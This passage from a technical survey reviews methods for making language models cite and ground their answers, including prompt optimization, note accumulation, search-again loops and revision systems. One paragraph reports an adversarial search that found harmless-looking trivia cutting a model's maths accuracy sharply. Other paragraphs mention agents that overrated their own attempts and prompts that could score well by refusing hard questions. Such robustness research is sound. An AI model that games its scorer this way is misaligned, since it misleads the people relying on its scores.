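FullCite did not have the highest evidence score on any of the three datasets. On ASQA, a simpler method that wrote the answer first and then looked for matching sentences scored 75.07. ASQA supplied fewer than two documents per question on average, which makes this search easy. The same method scored only 16.83 on BioASQ, which supplied five documents per question. This method is also post-rationalization by design. ReClaim, which fine-tunes separate models to write claims and evidence, scored highest on BioASQ (43.96) and ExpertQA (33.55).

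### Early documents and yes/no questions

Every BioASQ question came with five documents, but 81.8% of the citations from prompting went to the first two. An even spread would give them 40%. Enforcing the format did not help, as the share was 82.3% with matching and 83.9% with constrained decoding. Yeginbergen and colleagues attribute this to a known tendency of language models to neglect the middle of a long prompt, but the first documents may also have been the most useful. Rerunning the questions with the documents shuffled would separate these explanations, and any team can do this with its own passages. If citations still favor the first two documents after shuffling, the search program's ranking partly determines which sources users see.

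The models also tended to answer yes/no questions without citing anything. With prompting, only 35.6% of yes/no answers on BioASQ and 52.5% on ExpertQA had a citation. Matching afterwards raised these figures to 91.5% and 74.9%, but the answers got worse. Their macro-F1, a score that weighs "yes" and "no" equally, fell from 81.77 to 69.47 on BioASQ and from 60.68 to 48.39 on ExpertQA.

Yeginbergen and colleagues discount the higher scores from prompting because those answers often lacked citations. The missing citations are a fair reason not to call the answers grounded, but they don't explain why enforcing citations made answers less accurate. Refusals probably don't explain the drop on BioASQ, where the model declined only 3.5% of questions. A less drastic remedy to try is a prompt that asks for "yes" or "no" followed by a full sentence stating the evidence, with a citation. Scoring yes/no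 questions separately will show whether it helps.

### What a matching quotation proves

A quotation that matches the document exactly may still not support the claim. One ASQA question asks where *Three Billboards Outside Ebbing, Missouri* was filmed. Yeginbergen and colleagues removed questions like this from their test because the supplied document only introduces the film. Suppose a model answered "Missouri" and quoted the document's opening words, which give the film's title and call it a 2017 crime drama. The quotation would pass any check for exact wording, but the answer would be wrong because the film was shot in North Carolina.

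Correcting a quotation after the answer is written can hide this kind of error. FullCite measures the similarity of two texts by dividing the number of distinct words they share by the number of distinct words in both together, and accepts a match at 0.7 or above. For example, a model might misquote a trial report as "The drug did reduce deaths among older patients", omitting "not" before "reduce". The two versions share eight of nine distinct words, a similarity of 0.89. The software would insert the correct quotation but leave the claim next to it, that the drug works, unchanged.

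After confirming that the quotation is real, a checker therefore has to compare the claim with it. Yeginbergen and colleagues used GPT-5.4 for this comparison, and it gave all three methods high average support scores, with the highest going to matching afterwards. They also warn that simple similarity between a claim and its quotation is weak evidence, because the model writes both together and they tend to sound alike. Neither check shows whether the model used the passage, so the word-planting and date-changing tests are still necessary.

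### Citation features from model providers

Some providers now build citations into their products. With Anthropic's models, a developer attaches documents to a request and turns citations on. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, the service splits plain text and PDFs into sentences, the smallest units the model can cite. The answer comes back in pieces, each with the exact text it cites and that text's character positions (for plain text) or page numbers (for PDFs). Developers who want larger or smaller units can divide the documents into blocks themselves. All of Anthropic's active models support the feature.

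The model produces only a pointer, and the software copies the quotation from the document. This avoids misquotation, and the developer doesn't pay for the quoted text as output. In an earlier version of the documentation, Anthropic guaranteed that every pointer would be valid, and it reports higher recall and precision than with prompting in its own tests. But a valid pointer is only evidence that the text exists, so the developer still needs to check that the text supports the claim.

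Formatting instructions can interfere with the feature. If a prompt asks for only JSON, a structured data format, the response may contain few or no citations. Anthropic suggests asking for one line per field and converting the lines to structured data afterwards. It also tells developers to check that every field has a value and a citation, because the service guarantees neither. The feature can't cite scanned PDFs without extractable text.

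OpenAI's file search tool, which searches uploaded files, gives less detail. A file citation contains the file's name and identifier and the position in the answer where the citation belongs, but no quotation or page number, so someone checking a claim against a 200-page manual has to find the passage. For finer citations, developers can follow OpenAI's formatting guide by labelling the blocks themselves, asking for a particular marker in the prompt and extracting the markers with code. FullCite's results come from two small open models, so they are weak evidence of how well either company's feature performs.

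### Letting a model rewrite the prompt

Improving a prompt by hand means reading failures, guessing at a better instruction and trying again. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, automated this process. Their program needs a starting prompt, a set of training questions, a separate validation set, and a scorer that returns a number and a written explanation. It then repeats these steps until it reaches a fixed number of trial runs:

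1. Choose a prompt from the pool, which at first contains only the starting prompt.
2. Run it on three training questions and record the model's reasoning, searches, answers and scores.
3. Give a language model the prompt, those records and the scorer's explanations, and ask it to write a better prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same three questions. If it scores higher, add it to the pool and score it on the whole validation set.

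At the end, the program returns the prompt with the best average score on the validation set. To choose which prompt to rewrite at each step, it considers those that do best on at least one validation question, removes any that another prompt matches or beats on every question, and favours those that lead on more questions. Instructions from a prompt that handles one unusual kind of question well can then carry over into later prompts. On four tasks with Qwen3-8B, this method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when the program always rewrote the prompt with the best average.

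One of the tasks was HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one document. The system searched once, summarised what it found and searched again. The starting prompt for the second search asked for a query, given the question and the summary. GEPA's version told the model to look for what was still missing and not to repeat the question. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question concerns the whole region, the new query should name the region. GEPA based these instructions on feedback from a scorer that listed the relevant documents the search had missed.

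Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that generates several answers to each question and adjusts the model's weights to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. All scores below are for Qwen3-8B.

| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO (24,000 runs) | GEPA | Trial runs for GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-document questions) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
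| HoVer (finding documents to check a claim) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| IFBench (following format rules) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition maths) | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six tasks, though by less than a point on LiveBench-Math. GRPO was clearly better on the sixth, competition maths. The biggest differences were on the two tasks that involve document search, which are the closest to grounded answering. GRPO gained only one point on HotpotQA, which may mean it needed longer training. Agrawal and colleagues note that other projects have used up to hundreds of thousands of runs.

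The headline figure of "up to 35x fewer" runs comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs, but a user wouldn't know at that point that no better prompt was coming. GEPA's total budgets were between 3 and 13 times smaller than GRPO's, and most of GEPA's runs were spent on validation. HotpotQA had 300 validation questions, so a budget of 6,871 runs was enough to score about 22 prompts in full. A smaller validation set would take fewer runs but make it easier to pick a prompt that scored well by chance.

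The method also works on closed models, since it changes only text. GPT-4.1 mini's average on the six tasks rose from 53.0 to 65.2, at a total cost of $86. MIPROv2, an optimizer that chooses instructions and worked examples together, reached 58.7 with prompts up to nine times as long. Agrawal and colleagues think newer models follow detailed instructions well enough to rely less on examples. They also report that prompts written for Qwen3-8B improved GPT-4.1 mini's performance.

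Gains from prompt optimization vary widely between tasks. Lemos, Alves and Ferraz (2025), in *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?*, tried several optimizers from the DSPy software library. Accuracy rose from 46.2% to 64.0% at judging prompts, but only from 85% to 90% at routing requests. The score used to choose worked examples also mattered. When asked to spot faulty code, GPT-4o-mini with its original prompt caught every fault but also flagged a lot of good code. Choosing examples for overall accuracy raised accuracy from 64% to 82%. Choosing them for the share of faults caught raised accuracy only to 70%, because that share was already 100%.

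Neither GEPA nor the DSPy experiments measured citations. HotpotQA scores the answer, and HoVer scores whether the search found the right documents. To optimize for grounding, a team could use an entailment model as the scorer and give a list of unsupported claims to the model that rewrites the prompt. The score should also cover correctness and needless refusals. Otherwise, a prompt could score well by making the model decline hard questions or copy whole passages. A prompt can also overfit to its scorer, so the final test needs new questions and preferably a different scorer.

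An optimized prompt can also be fragile. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find harmless-looking additions that would hurt GPT-5 Mini on competition maths. Adding trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins to a prompt with a strict answer format cut the model's accuracy from 76% to 10%. Most replies ended with the placeholder from the format instructions instead of an answer. This wording came from a deliberate search, so an ordinary prompt is unlikely to fail so badly. But a citation prompt also combines a strict format with text that may be irrelevant, so it is worth testing with some irrelevant passages included.

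### Notes that accumulate in use

A prompt that GEPA produces stays the same after deployment, so a team can test it once and know that it was used for every user. Other systems write notes on the questions they handle and add them to later prompts. These notes can capture patterns that were absent from the training questions, but the team no longer has a fixed prompt to test. Such a system also needs a way to identify its good answers.

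TF-TTCL, a method from Zheng and colleagues, writes rules by contrasting better and worse answers without using an answer key. For maths questions, it rewrites the question four ways, generates five answers in all and treats the most common one as correct. In one example, where Henry and three friends share some pizzas, the resulting rules are to count everyone, including Henry, and not to divide by the number of friends alone. For open-ended questions, the method treats the answers most similar to its first answer as the better ones.

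With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TF-TTCL raised accuracy on GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, from 82.5% to 87.5%, but doubled the response time from 2.05 to 4.11 seconds. Picking rules from the store at random instead of by relevance still gave 87.4%, so the gain did not depend on finding the right rule for each problem. The choice of rules mattered more on finance questions, though the score there measured word overlap with a reference answer.

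Majority voting is risky for grounded answers. Suppose a company's new price list conflicts with a price the model learned in training. If three of the model's five answers give the remembered price, the method will treat that price as correct and may write a rule against the answer based on the new list.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares notes written with and without access to correct answers. Its system, ACE, has one model attempt a task, draw lessons from the attempt and turn them into short notes. Each note has counters for how often the model marked it helpful or harmful. Ordinary code then adds the notes to the list, because having a model rewrite the whole list can destroy it. With an earlier method, one rewrite shrank the notes from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model scored without notes.

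ACE was tested with DeepSeek-V3.1 on two financial tasks, with notes added after each question. In FiNER, the model labels items in company filings with one of 139 types, and in Formula, it does calculations. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Notes | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| Written with correct answers available | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| Written without correct answers | 67.3 | 78.5 |

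Without correct answers, notes helped with calculations but made labelling worse than having no notes. Zhang and colleagues attribute such losses to misleading feedback. ACE did much better on AppWorld, where the model writes code to operate apps and can see whether the code runs. A grounded system has weaker feedback, because an entailment model can check whether a passage supports a claim but not whether it is the right passage. Zhang and colleagues also expect less benefit on tasks like HotpotQA, where short general instructions often work better than long notes.

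A wrong note can keep causing errors after someone deletes it. Suppose a system answers staff questions from a handbook and a series of bulletins. After a few questions about leave, it writes the note "For leave, cite the handbook and ignore the bulletins." Later a bulletin changes the leave allowance, but the system still gives the old figure and cites the handbook. Citation recall stays high because the handbook supports that figure, and the note's "helpful" count keeps rising. When an employee complains, an administrator deletes the note. But the saved answers still show the system citing the handbook for leave and scoring well, so it may write the same note again the next time it summarises its experience.

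Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They found links between earlier and later notes that fit this pattern, though the links don't prove that the earlier notes caused the later errors. They propose keeping records of what happened, writing fresh guidance from the relevant records for each task, and discarding it afterwards. They tested this on simulated household, shopping and science tasks. With Qwen3-Coder-Next on the science tasks, the success rate was 27% without memory, 34% with stored notes, 44% with stored records and 53% with temporary guidance. With Llama-4-Scout, storing both notes and records gave 7%, compared with 9% without memory. Temporary guidance doesn't remove the problem entirely, since the records may contain mistakes that earlier guidance caused.

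Other experiments with agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps, show how bad notes get in and spread. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that many self-written lessons helped with similar tasks but did harm on tasks that only looked similar. Broad lessons did the most damage, and errors built up when the agent kept every lesson that improved the case it came from. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), adding errors to a driving agent's starting memory made its performance fall quickly within 500 runs. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) describes earlier work in which agents scored their own attempts too generously and then reused the wrong ones. It also cites evidence that the order of tasks can change results.

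These studies measured task success or answer accuracy, and none of the results for TF-TTCL or ACE includes a citation score. A team that wants to use accumulated notes in a grounded system would have to measure their effect on citations itself, which it can do by saving a dated copy of the notes and rerunning its fixed questions with and without them. The fixed set should include questions that resemble the ones that led to each note but need a different source, such as a question about leave that can be answered only from a bulletin.

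## Searching again for claims that lack support

A better prompt can't supply a fact that the first search missed. One remedy is to use the model's draft answer to guide the next search. A checker picks out the draft's unsupported claims, the system searches for evidence on them, and the model answers again. The checker can be the model itself, a second language model or an entailment model.

AGREE, the system from Ye and colleagues, is an early and well-documented example. Its experiments used 2023 models that are now outdated, so the scores don't reflect current performance, but they show how much of the improvement came from fine-tuning and how much from the search loop.

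### AGREE's loop, step by step

Ye and colleagues trained AGREE's model to check its own drafts. They took 4,500 questions and claims without reference answers and sampled four responses to each from the original model. An entailment model called TRUE then matched each sentence to its best supporting passage or marked it as unsupported. The researchers kept the best-supported response to each question or claim and fine-tuned the model to reproduce it with its citations, followed by a list of its unsupported sentences. One training question was whether Robert Wadlow, a very tall man, could have looked down on the bald spot of Frankenstein's monster. The list for that answer includes "Robert Wadlow was 8 feet 11 inches tall" because none of the passages gave his height.

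The loop needs a question *Q*, a collection of documents, the number of passages *k* that the model reads at once, and a limit *B* on model calls:

1. Search with *Q* and put the top *k* passages in a working set *W*. Start two empty lists, *R* for passages the model has cited and *S* for passages it has seen.
2. Give the model *Q* and *W*. It returns an answer, the passages it cited and any unsupported sentences.
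3. Add the cited passages to *R*, leaving out duplicates, and add everything in *W* to *S*.
4. If there are unsupported sentences, search with them. Otherwise, search with *Q* again.
5. Build a new working set from the first *k* passages of this list: everything in *R*, then the new results that are not in *S*.
6. Go back to step 2 until the model has run *B* times, then return the last answer and its citations.

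Ye and colleagues set *B* to 4. The loop has no early exit, so it uses all four calls even if the first draft is fully supported. The model writes each answer from scratch, which they found produced more fluent text than editing the previous answer.

Some of these rules could make the final answer worse. Cited passages go first in step 5, so once *R* holds *k* passages there is no room for new evidence. A passage that the model saw but didn't cite can never come back, even if it would support a claim in a later draft. The loop also returns the last answer without checking whether an earlier one was better.

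In one of the paper's examples, the question is where the largest recorded wave occurred. The first search found a passage on the 1958 megatsunami in Lituya Bay, Alaska, but the passage did not identify it as the largest on record. The model answered "Lituya Bay, Alaska" without a citation, then added a cited sentence about the 1958 event. A second search, with the uncited sentence as the query, found a passage on tsunamis that described the 1958 wave as the highest ever recorded, at 524 metres. The loop kept the same answer and added a citation to that passage.

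When every sentence already has support, the second search can make the answer more complete. When asked who played the Weasley brothers in *Harry Potter*, the model first named only the twins who played Fred and George. A second search with the same question, skipping passages already seen, found the actor who played Percy. The final answer still left out the actor who played Ron, although every sentence in it had a citation.

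### What tuning added and what the loop added

Ye and colleagues tested Google's text-bison and Meta's Llama-2-13B on five sets of questions. Two of these, NQ and StrategyQA, also supplied training questions, which were different from the test questions. StrategyQA has yes/no questions that need several steps of reasoning. Training also used claims from FEVER, a fact-checking set. The other three test sets, ASQA, QAMPARI and Enterprise, were not used in training. Enterprise is a private set of customer-service questions with its own documents. The table shows citation recall as a percentage, with changes in percentage points.

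| Model and questions | Few-shot prompt | Tuned | Tuned plus loop | Change from tuning | Change from loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-bison, NQ | 52.1 | 67.9 | 70.1 | +15.8 | +2.2 |
| text-bison, StrategyQA | 13.6 | 33.4 | 39.2 | +19.8 | +5.8 |
| text-bison, ASQA | 47.3 | 65.9 | 73.2 | +18.6 | +7.3 |
| text-bison, QAMPARI | 22.7 | 60.1 | 62.9 | +37.4 | +2.8 |
| text-bison, Enterprise | 30.2 | 55.8 | 57.2 | +25.6 | +1.4 |
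| Llama-2-13B, NQ | 42.8 | 50.5 | 62.0 | +7.7 | +11.5 |
| Llama-2-13B, StrategyQA | 20.6 | 25.5 | 30.2 | +4.9 | +4.7 |
| Llama-2-13B, ASQA | 38.2 | 50.2 | 64.0 | +12.0 | +13.8 |
| Llama-2-13B, QAMPARI | 10.2 | 40.4 | 51.4 | +30.2 | +11.0 |
| Llama-2-13B, Enterprise | 30.6 | 50.6 | 50.4 | +20.0 | −0.2 |

Tuning raised text-bison's recall by an average of 23 points, and the loop raised it by 4. For Llama-2-13B, tuning raised recall by an average of 15 points and the loop by 8, with the loop contributing more than tuning on NQ and ASQA. The weaker model may have had more to gain from a second attempt.

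On Enterprise, the only dataset not based on Wikipedia, tuning helped both models a lot, but the loop barely helped. Ye and colleagues don't explain why. The company's documents may not have contained the missing evidence, or the search program may have handled them badly. A team with private documents therefore can't count on the loop helping as much as it did on Wikipedia.

The loop also raised correctness by 0.8 to 3.7 points in seven of the eight comparisons that had an answer key. In the eighth, Llama-2-13B on StrategyQA, correctness fell by 0.4 points. Tuning alone had little effect on correctness, except that Llama-2-13B dropped from 21.0% to 17.1% on QAMPARI.

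The few-shot prompt used about 2,800 tokens per question because it included worked examples. The tuned model needed no examples and used 1,210, so the loop's four calls used 4,840. Four calls with the few-shot prompt would use about 11,200 tokens, not counting any separate checker. Since tuning is done only once, whether it is worthwhile depends partly on how many questions the system will answer.

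Neither the paper nor its appendices test the loop on an untuned model. An untuned model might do worse because the loop depends on an accurate list of unsupported sentences, and the prompted models often cited passages that didn't support their claims. The paper also doesn't compare the loop with another way of using four calls. In ALCE's experiment, picking the best of four answers added 11 points of recall on ASQA without a new search. AGREE's loop added 7 points on ASQA for text-bison and 14 for Llama-2-13B, so any team considering a loop should also try picking the best of several answers, which is simpler.

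Recall depended heavily on the training data. When Ye and colleagues trained text-bison on NQ alone, recall from a single call was 56.0% on ASQA, 43.7% on QAMPARI and 40.5% on Enterprise. Training on all three training sets raised it to 65.9%, 60.1% and 55.8%. The added variety probably helped, but the three sets also supplied more examples (4,500, including 2,500 from NQ). Even training on NQ alone gave better citations than the few-shot prompt on all five test sets.

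They also trained Llama-2-13B on answers written by text-bison, the stronger model. With a single call, it reached 59.1% on NQ, 58.5% on ASQA and 52.5% on QAMPARI. The version trained on its own answers needed four calls to reach 62.0%, 64.0% and 51.4%. Better training examples thus gave much of the loop's benefit with a quarter of the calls per question, except on Enterprise, where recall fell slightly to 48.1%.

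### Checking with a smaller model

*CaLM* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a loop that needs no fine-tuning. The main model answers from the top five passages and cites them. A smaller model then answers the same question using only the cited passages. If the citations are sufficient, the smaller model should reach the same answer. If an important passage is missing, the smaller model is less likely than the main model to fill the gap from memory.

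Software counts the pairs of consecutive words that the two answers share, and accepts the main model's answer if the overlap is high enough. Otherwise it keeps the statements that appear in both answers, along with their passages, and fills the remaining places with the next passages from the original search ranking. The main model then corrects its draft. This repeats for at most four rounds, though Hsu and colleagues found that the gains leveled off after the third.

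Unlike AGREE, CaLM never uses a claim from the draft as a search query. This prevents false claims from affecting what it retrieves, but it also means CaLM can't find a passage that ranked too low for the original question.

The table compares a single call with the full loop, using Llama-based Tulu-2-13B as the smaller model. Correctness is the share of expected answers or claims found, and for QAMPARI five correct answers count as complete.

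| Main model and questions | Correctness, one call | Correctness, CaLM | Citation recall, one call | Citation recall, CaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, ASQA | 41.9 | 45.0 | 77.9 | 78.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, QAMPARI | 17.3 | 18.6 | 20.8 | 24.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Reddit questions | 12.9 | 12.9 | 49.3 | 51.9 |
| text-unicorn, ASQA | 39.8 | 44.2 | 68.0 | 72.4 |
| text-unicorn, QAMPARI | 21.4 | 22.8 | 25.2 | 28.3 |
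| text-unicorn, Reddit questions | 12.2 | 12.0 | 32.1 | 43.6 |

Citation recall rose by 2 to 12 points in five of the six comparisons and barely changed in the sixth. The paper's headline averages look better because on ASQA and the Reddit questions they include a fluency score, which measures how closely answers resemble human writing. For text-unicorn, a Google model, the average on ASQA rose by 7.2 points, about two-thirds of which came from the fluency score.

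CaLM did better than a method that used a similar number of calls to sample nine answers and then choose the most consistent one. With text-unicorn on ASQA, that method's citation recall was 67.6%, no better than a single answer's. This suggests that extra calls alone are not enough to improve citation recall, although the method chose answers for consistency rather than for their citations.

The checker's size mattered less than which passages it received. On QAMPARI with text-unicorn, the average of the correctness and citation scores was 24.6 without checking, 27.5 with Tulu-2-13B as the checker and 27.2 when text-unicorn checked its own output. Giving Tulu-2-13B all five passages instead of only the cited ones reduced the average to 25.6. A team with only one model can therefore try the method by calling that model again with only the cited passages.

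Showing the smaller model only the cited passages can also hide a contradiction. For a question about which films John Carpenter both directed and scored, the main model's first-round answer included *The Thing* and the smaller model's did not. In the second round, the main model cited a passage that lists *The Thing* among Carpenter's films and mentions that he composed the music for most of them. Given only that passage, the smaller model also included *The Thing*. Another passage in the main model's prompt listed it among the films he did not score, but the main model did not cite that passage, so the smaller model never received it.

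### Checking only when support is missing

A loop can save money by searching only when the draft needs it. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) describes a test of this approach on two models with tool access. Of the 64 cases where the models needed evidence, 21 ended with an unsupported answer; 10 of these answers were wrong and 11 were right by luck. A control program that could not see the correct answers flagged all 21 and requested the missing evidence. The models then corrected the 10 wrong answers and kept the 11 right ones with evidence to support them.

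This result is encouraging for selective checking, which needed 21 extra requests rather than 64. But each request returned evidence that settled the question, which an ordinary search often won't do. The experiment also can't show how often the program would interrupt good answers in normal use, because 30 of its 32 control cases contained more evidence than the model needed.

Another option is to re-examine the passages already found. *VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) has the language model draft a cited answer, then uses an entailment model to discard every statement that its cited passages don't support. Next, the language model judges whether each passage is useful and answers the question from each useful passage alone. After a second entailment check, it merges the surviving statements and their citations into a final answer. With five passages, this takes up to 12 calls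 to the language model: one for the draft, five to judge the passages, up to five for the separate answers and one to merge them.

Qian and colleagues report significantly better citations and similar correctness across five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The separate answers can recover a good claim that the first check discarded because of a wrong citation. But the method has no entailment check after the final merge, so it depends on the model following the instruction not to change the meaning.

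### Revising a finished draft

Some systems search only after the first answer is complete, which lets them work on text from any model. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, a different team from the one behind ALCE, built an influential system of this kind. RARR uses a prompted language model for most of its steps:

1. Write questions that cover every fact in the draft.
2. Search the web with each question and keep the most relevant four-sentence extract.
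3. Compare the draft with the extract. If they imply different answers to the question, edit the draft to match the extract and change as little else as possible.
4. Select up to five extracts to accompany the finished text as its sources.

For example, a draft might state that breathing switches between nostrils every 45 minutes during sleep. RARR searches for how often the switch happens, finds an article that gives about two hours, and replaces the number. It rejects any edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half of the original text.

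Human raters judged how many sentences had support before and after revision, and whether the revised text fully kept the original's intent. The results below are for answers that PaLM, a Google model, wrote to NQ questions. EFEC is an earlier fine-tuned editor, and LaMDA is a Google dialogue model that searches and rewrites its own replies.

| Editor | Sentences with support, before | Sentences with support, after | Drafts that kept their intent |
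|---|---|---|---|
| RARR | 35.4% | 43.4% | 90.0% |
| EFEC | 35.4% | 48.3% | 16.0% |
| LaMDA | 18.3% | 30.4% | 26.0% |

EFEC produced better-supported text, but usually by discarding much of the draft's content. RARR kept the drafts largely intact but left more than half their sentences unsupported. Gao, Dai and colleagues acknowledge that RARR tends to keep claims it can't support.

Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to improve RARR's search in *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate*. Their system, FIDES, breaks the draft into single facts, replaces pronouns with names, and uses the facts themselves as search queries. They tested it with GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. The main score, from 0 to 1, combines how well the evidence supports the answer with how little of the evidence is irrelevant. FIDES beat the best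 earlier method by an average of 0.13 to 0.19, depending on the model. With GPT-3.5 Turbo on NQ, FIDES scored 0.71 and RARR scored 0.53.

Most of FIDES's advantage came from finding different evidence. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, its edits raised the support score by an average of only about 0.01 across five sets of questions, compared with 0.07 for RARR. On one set, FIDES's edits lowered the score slightly. Yan and colleagues report rates of "abnormal" editing from 20% with Llama 3 70B to 44% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. These rates appear to count test results that got worse rather than individual edits that did harm.

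### Searching for confirmation

Searching with a claim can find pages that repeat it, even if it is false or out of date. Gao, Dai and colleagues tested this by replacing RARR's questions with sentences from the draft. One draft stated that California produces more peaches than any other state. Searching with that sentence found an article that supported it. Searching with "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article, which reported that South Carolina had overtaken California. RARR's score was lower with the question because correcting the draft required a larger edit.

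The same pattern appeared across the NQ answers. When RARR searched with sentences instead of questions, the automatic support score started higher (49.1 against 45.6) but rose less after editing (to 52.1 against 54.9). FIDES, which also searches with claims, similarly starts with high support and makes few edits. Its search may be better, but it may also find more pages that agree with the draft. Its main scores can't separate these explanations because they measure support rather than truth. Searching with claims can also expose errors. In one example, FIDES corrected a draft that placed Mount Rainier in Oregon instead of Washington.

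Some current models are also easily misled when they start from a wrong answer. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave ten models questions about fictional people and events, with small collections of documents to search. In one condition, the user suggested a wrong answer. The models could search or open documents up to eight times before answering. The table shows, in percentage points, how far accuracy fell compared with no suggestion, and how much less often the search results included a document supporting the right answer. Negative numbers mean an improvement.

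| Model | Fall in accuracy | Fall in finding the right evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

The table omits the tenth model, Claude Fable 5, because too many of its responses were unusable. The two GPT models' searches often missed the right evidence altogether. MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 found the right evidence about as often as before but gave more wrong answers, so better queries alone would not have fixed their errors. The three larger Claude models in the table were essentially unaffected.

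The wrong idea in this experiment came from a user, and a model may treat its own draft differently. The documents were also very short. Still, the results are a good reason to test any loop on drafts with a planted error. Asking the model to look for opposing evidence may not be enough, because Xiao and Yu found that accuracy was sometimes lower when models opened such evidence more often.

The order of search results also mattered. Nine of the models adopted a wrong answer 8 to 66 points more often when the first result supported it than when the first result supported the right answer. When the models received all the evidence in full, without searching, order had a detectable effect only on Qwen3-Next. The two tests differed in other ways, but the results suggest that when the collection is small enough, it is better to put complete passages in the prompt, as AGREE does.

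A team can reduce the risk of confirmation bias by turning each unsupported claim into a neutral question. If a draft claims "Laptop loans last 30 days", the system would search for "How long do laptop loans last?" It can also search for both the claim and the question and compare the results, which requires an extra search but may reveal that sources disagree.

### When revision makes an answer worse

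A revision can replace a correct statement with a false one that has a source. One draft correctly stated that the television series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC from 1988 to 1992. RARR found a page inviting viewers to watch it on MeTV, a channel that shows reruns, and changed NBC to MeTV. Because RARR keeps only one extract per question, a single misleading page can cause such an error.

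The check for disagreement prevents some bad edits. Without it, RARR edited a claim that ocean currents had brought a starfish to the Great Barrier Reef so that it named ballast water as the cause instead. This happened because the evidence described ballast water as a common way for marine species to spread, but it did not mention this starfish. On the NQ answers, removing the check lowered the automatic support score after editing from 54.9 to 50.6.

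Correcting one fact can also leave the rest of an answer inconsistent. In one draft, Homer Simpson has five fingers and therefore needs only one hand to count to five. RARR changed the number of fingers to four but kept the conclusion. On StrategyQA, where answers depend on such reasoning, all the revision methods reduced accuracy, by up to 2.6 points. On NQ, which asks for facts, RARR's revisions improved accuracy by about 5%.

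Deleting an unsupported sentence raises citation recall, as refusing a question does, even if the sentence was true and contained the most useful fact. One draft about an Indian pay commission named its chairman, gave the year it was created and gave the wrong year for its report. EFEC similarly deleted all of these details except the year of creation, while RARR corrected the report's year and kept everything else.

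Newer systems include instructions meant to limit this damage. *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a fact-checking system that may rewrite an unsupported sentence or give it a better source, and may delete it only if the evidence supports no version of it. The system in *Ask Before You Answer* (2026) tells the model to keep the wording wherever the check found no problem, and not to change a value if the quotation offered as evidence can't be found. Such rules can help keep a reviser from replacing a supported clause while fixing the one beside it, a problem that the survey *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes.

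Following those rules over a long document may still be difficult. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) found that deep research agents, which search for sources and write long reports, are unreliable at revising their reports over several turns. A system should therefore save every draft and check whether the last one still contains the correct, supported facts from the first. If it doesn't, the system can return the earlier draft or restore the lost sentences.

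### One entailment model as guide and grader

Ye and colleagues used the entailment model TRUE both to select AGREE's training answers and to score its results. Training on these answers teaches AGREE to write sentences that TRUE classifies as supported, including any it classifies wrongly. They acknowledge that their scores depend on the entailment model and that it handles partial support badly, but they report no human ratings of the citations. The large gains are unlikely to be entirely an artefact of using TRUE for both steps, but their actual size is uncertain.

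Human ratings from other studies show how far off automatic scores can be. For the NQ answers that RARR revised, the automatic support score was 54.9, while people found support for 43.4% of sentences. Revision raised the two scores by similar amounts, 9.3 and 8.0 points, perhaps because RARR guided its edits with a prompted language model rather than the scoring model. For FIDES, the correlation between automatic and human support scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.75 (1 is perfect) across three sets of questions.

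Using the same judge to trigger new searches and to score the final answer can hide an error completely. Suppose a draft gives last year's deadline and cites a page with this year's. If the entailment model misses the different date, the loop doesn't search again, and the final score counts the sentence as supported. As with an optimized prompt, a different judge should produce the final scores, and any hand check should include some sentences that the loop didn't flag.

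## Changing token probabilities and internal activations

A model may answer from memory even when given a careful prompt and the right passages. Developers who run the model themselves can address this by changing the token probabilities or the internal activations that produce them. The usual aim is better context adherence, which is how often the model follows the supplied passage when it conflicts with the model's parametric knowledge.

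### Comparing the model with and without the passage

Context-aware decoding runs the model twice for every token, once with the passage in the prompt and once without it. Each run gives every token in the vocabulary a score, from which the software calculates its probability. The method combines the two sets of scores before the software picks a token. Santosh, Elkhayat and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoLex*, give the rule as

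adjusted score = (1 + *a*) × score with the passage − *a* × score without it

where *a* sets the strength, and *a* = 0 gives ordinary decoding. A token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score, so the rule is equivalent to

adjusted probability ∝ *p*(with) × [*p*(with) / *p*(without)]ᵃ

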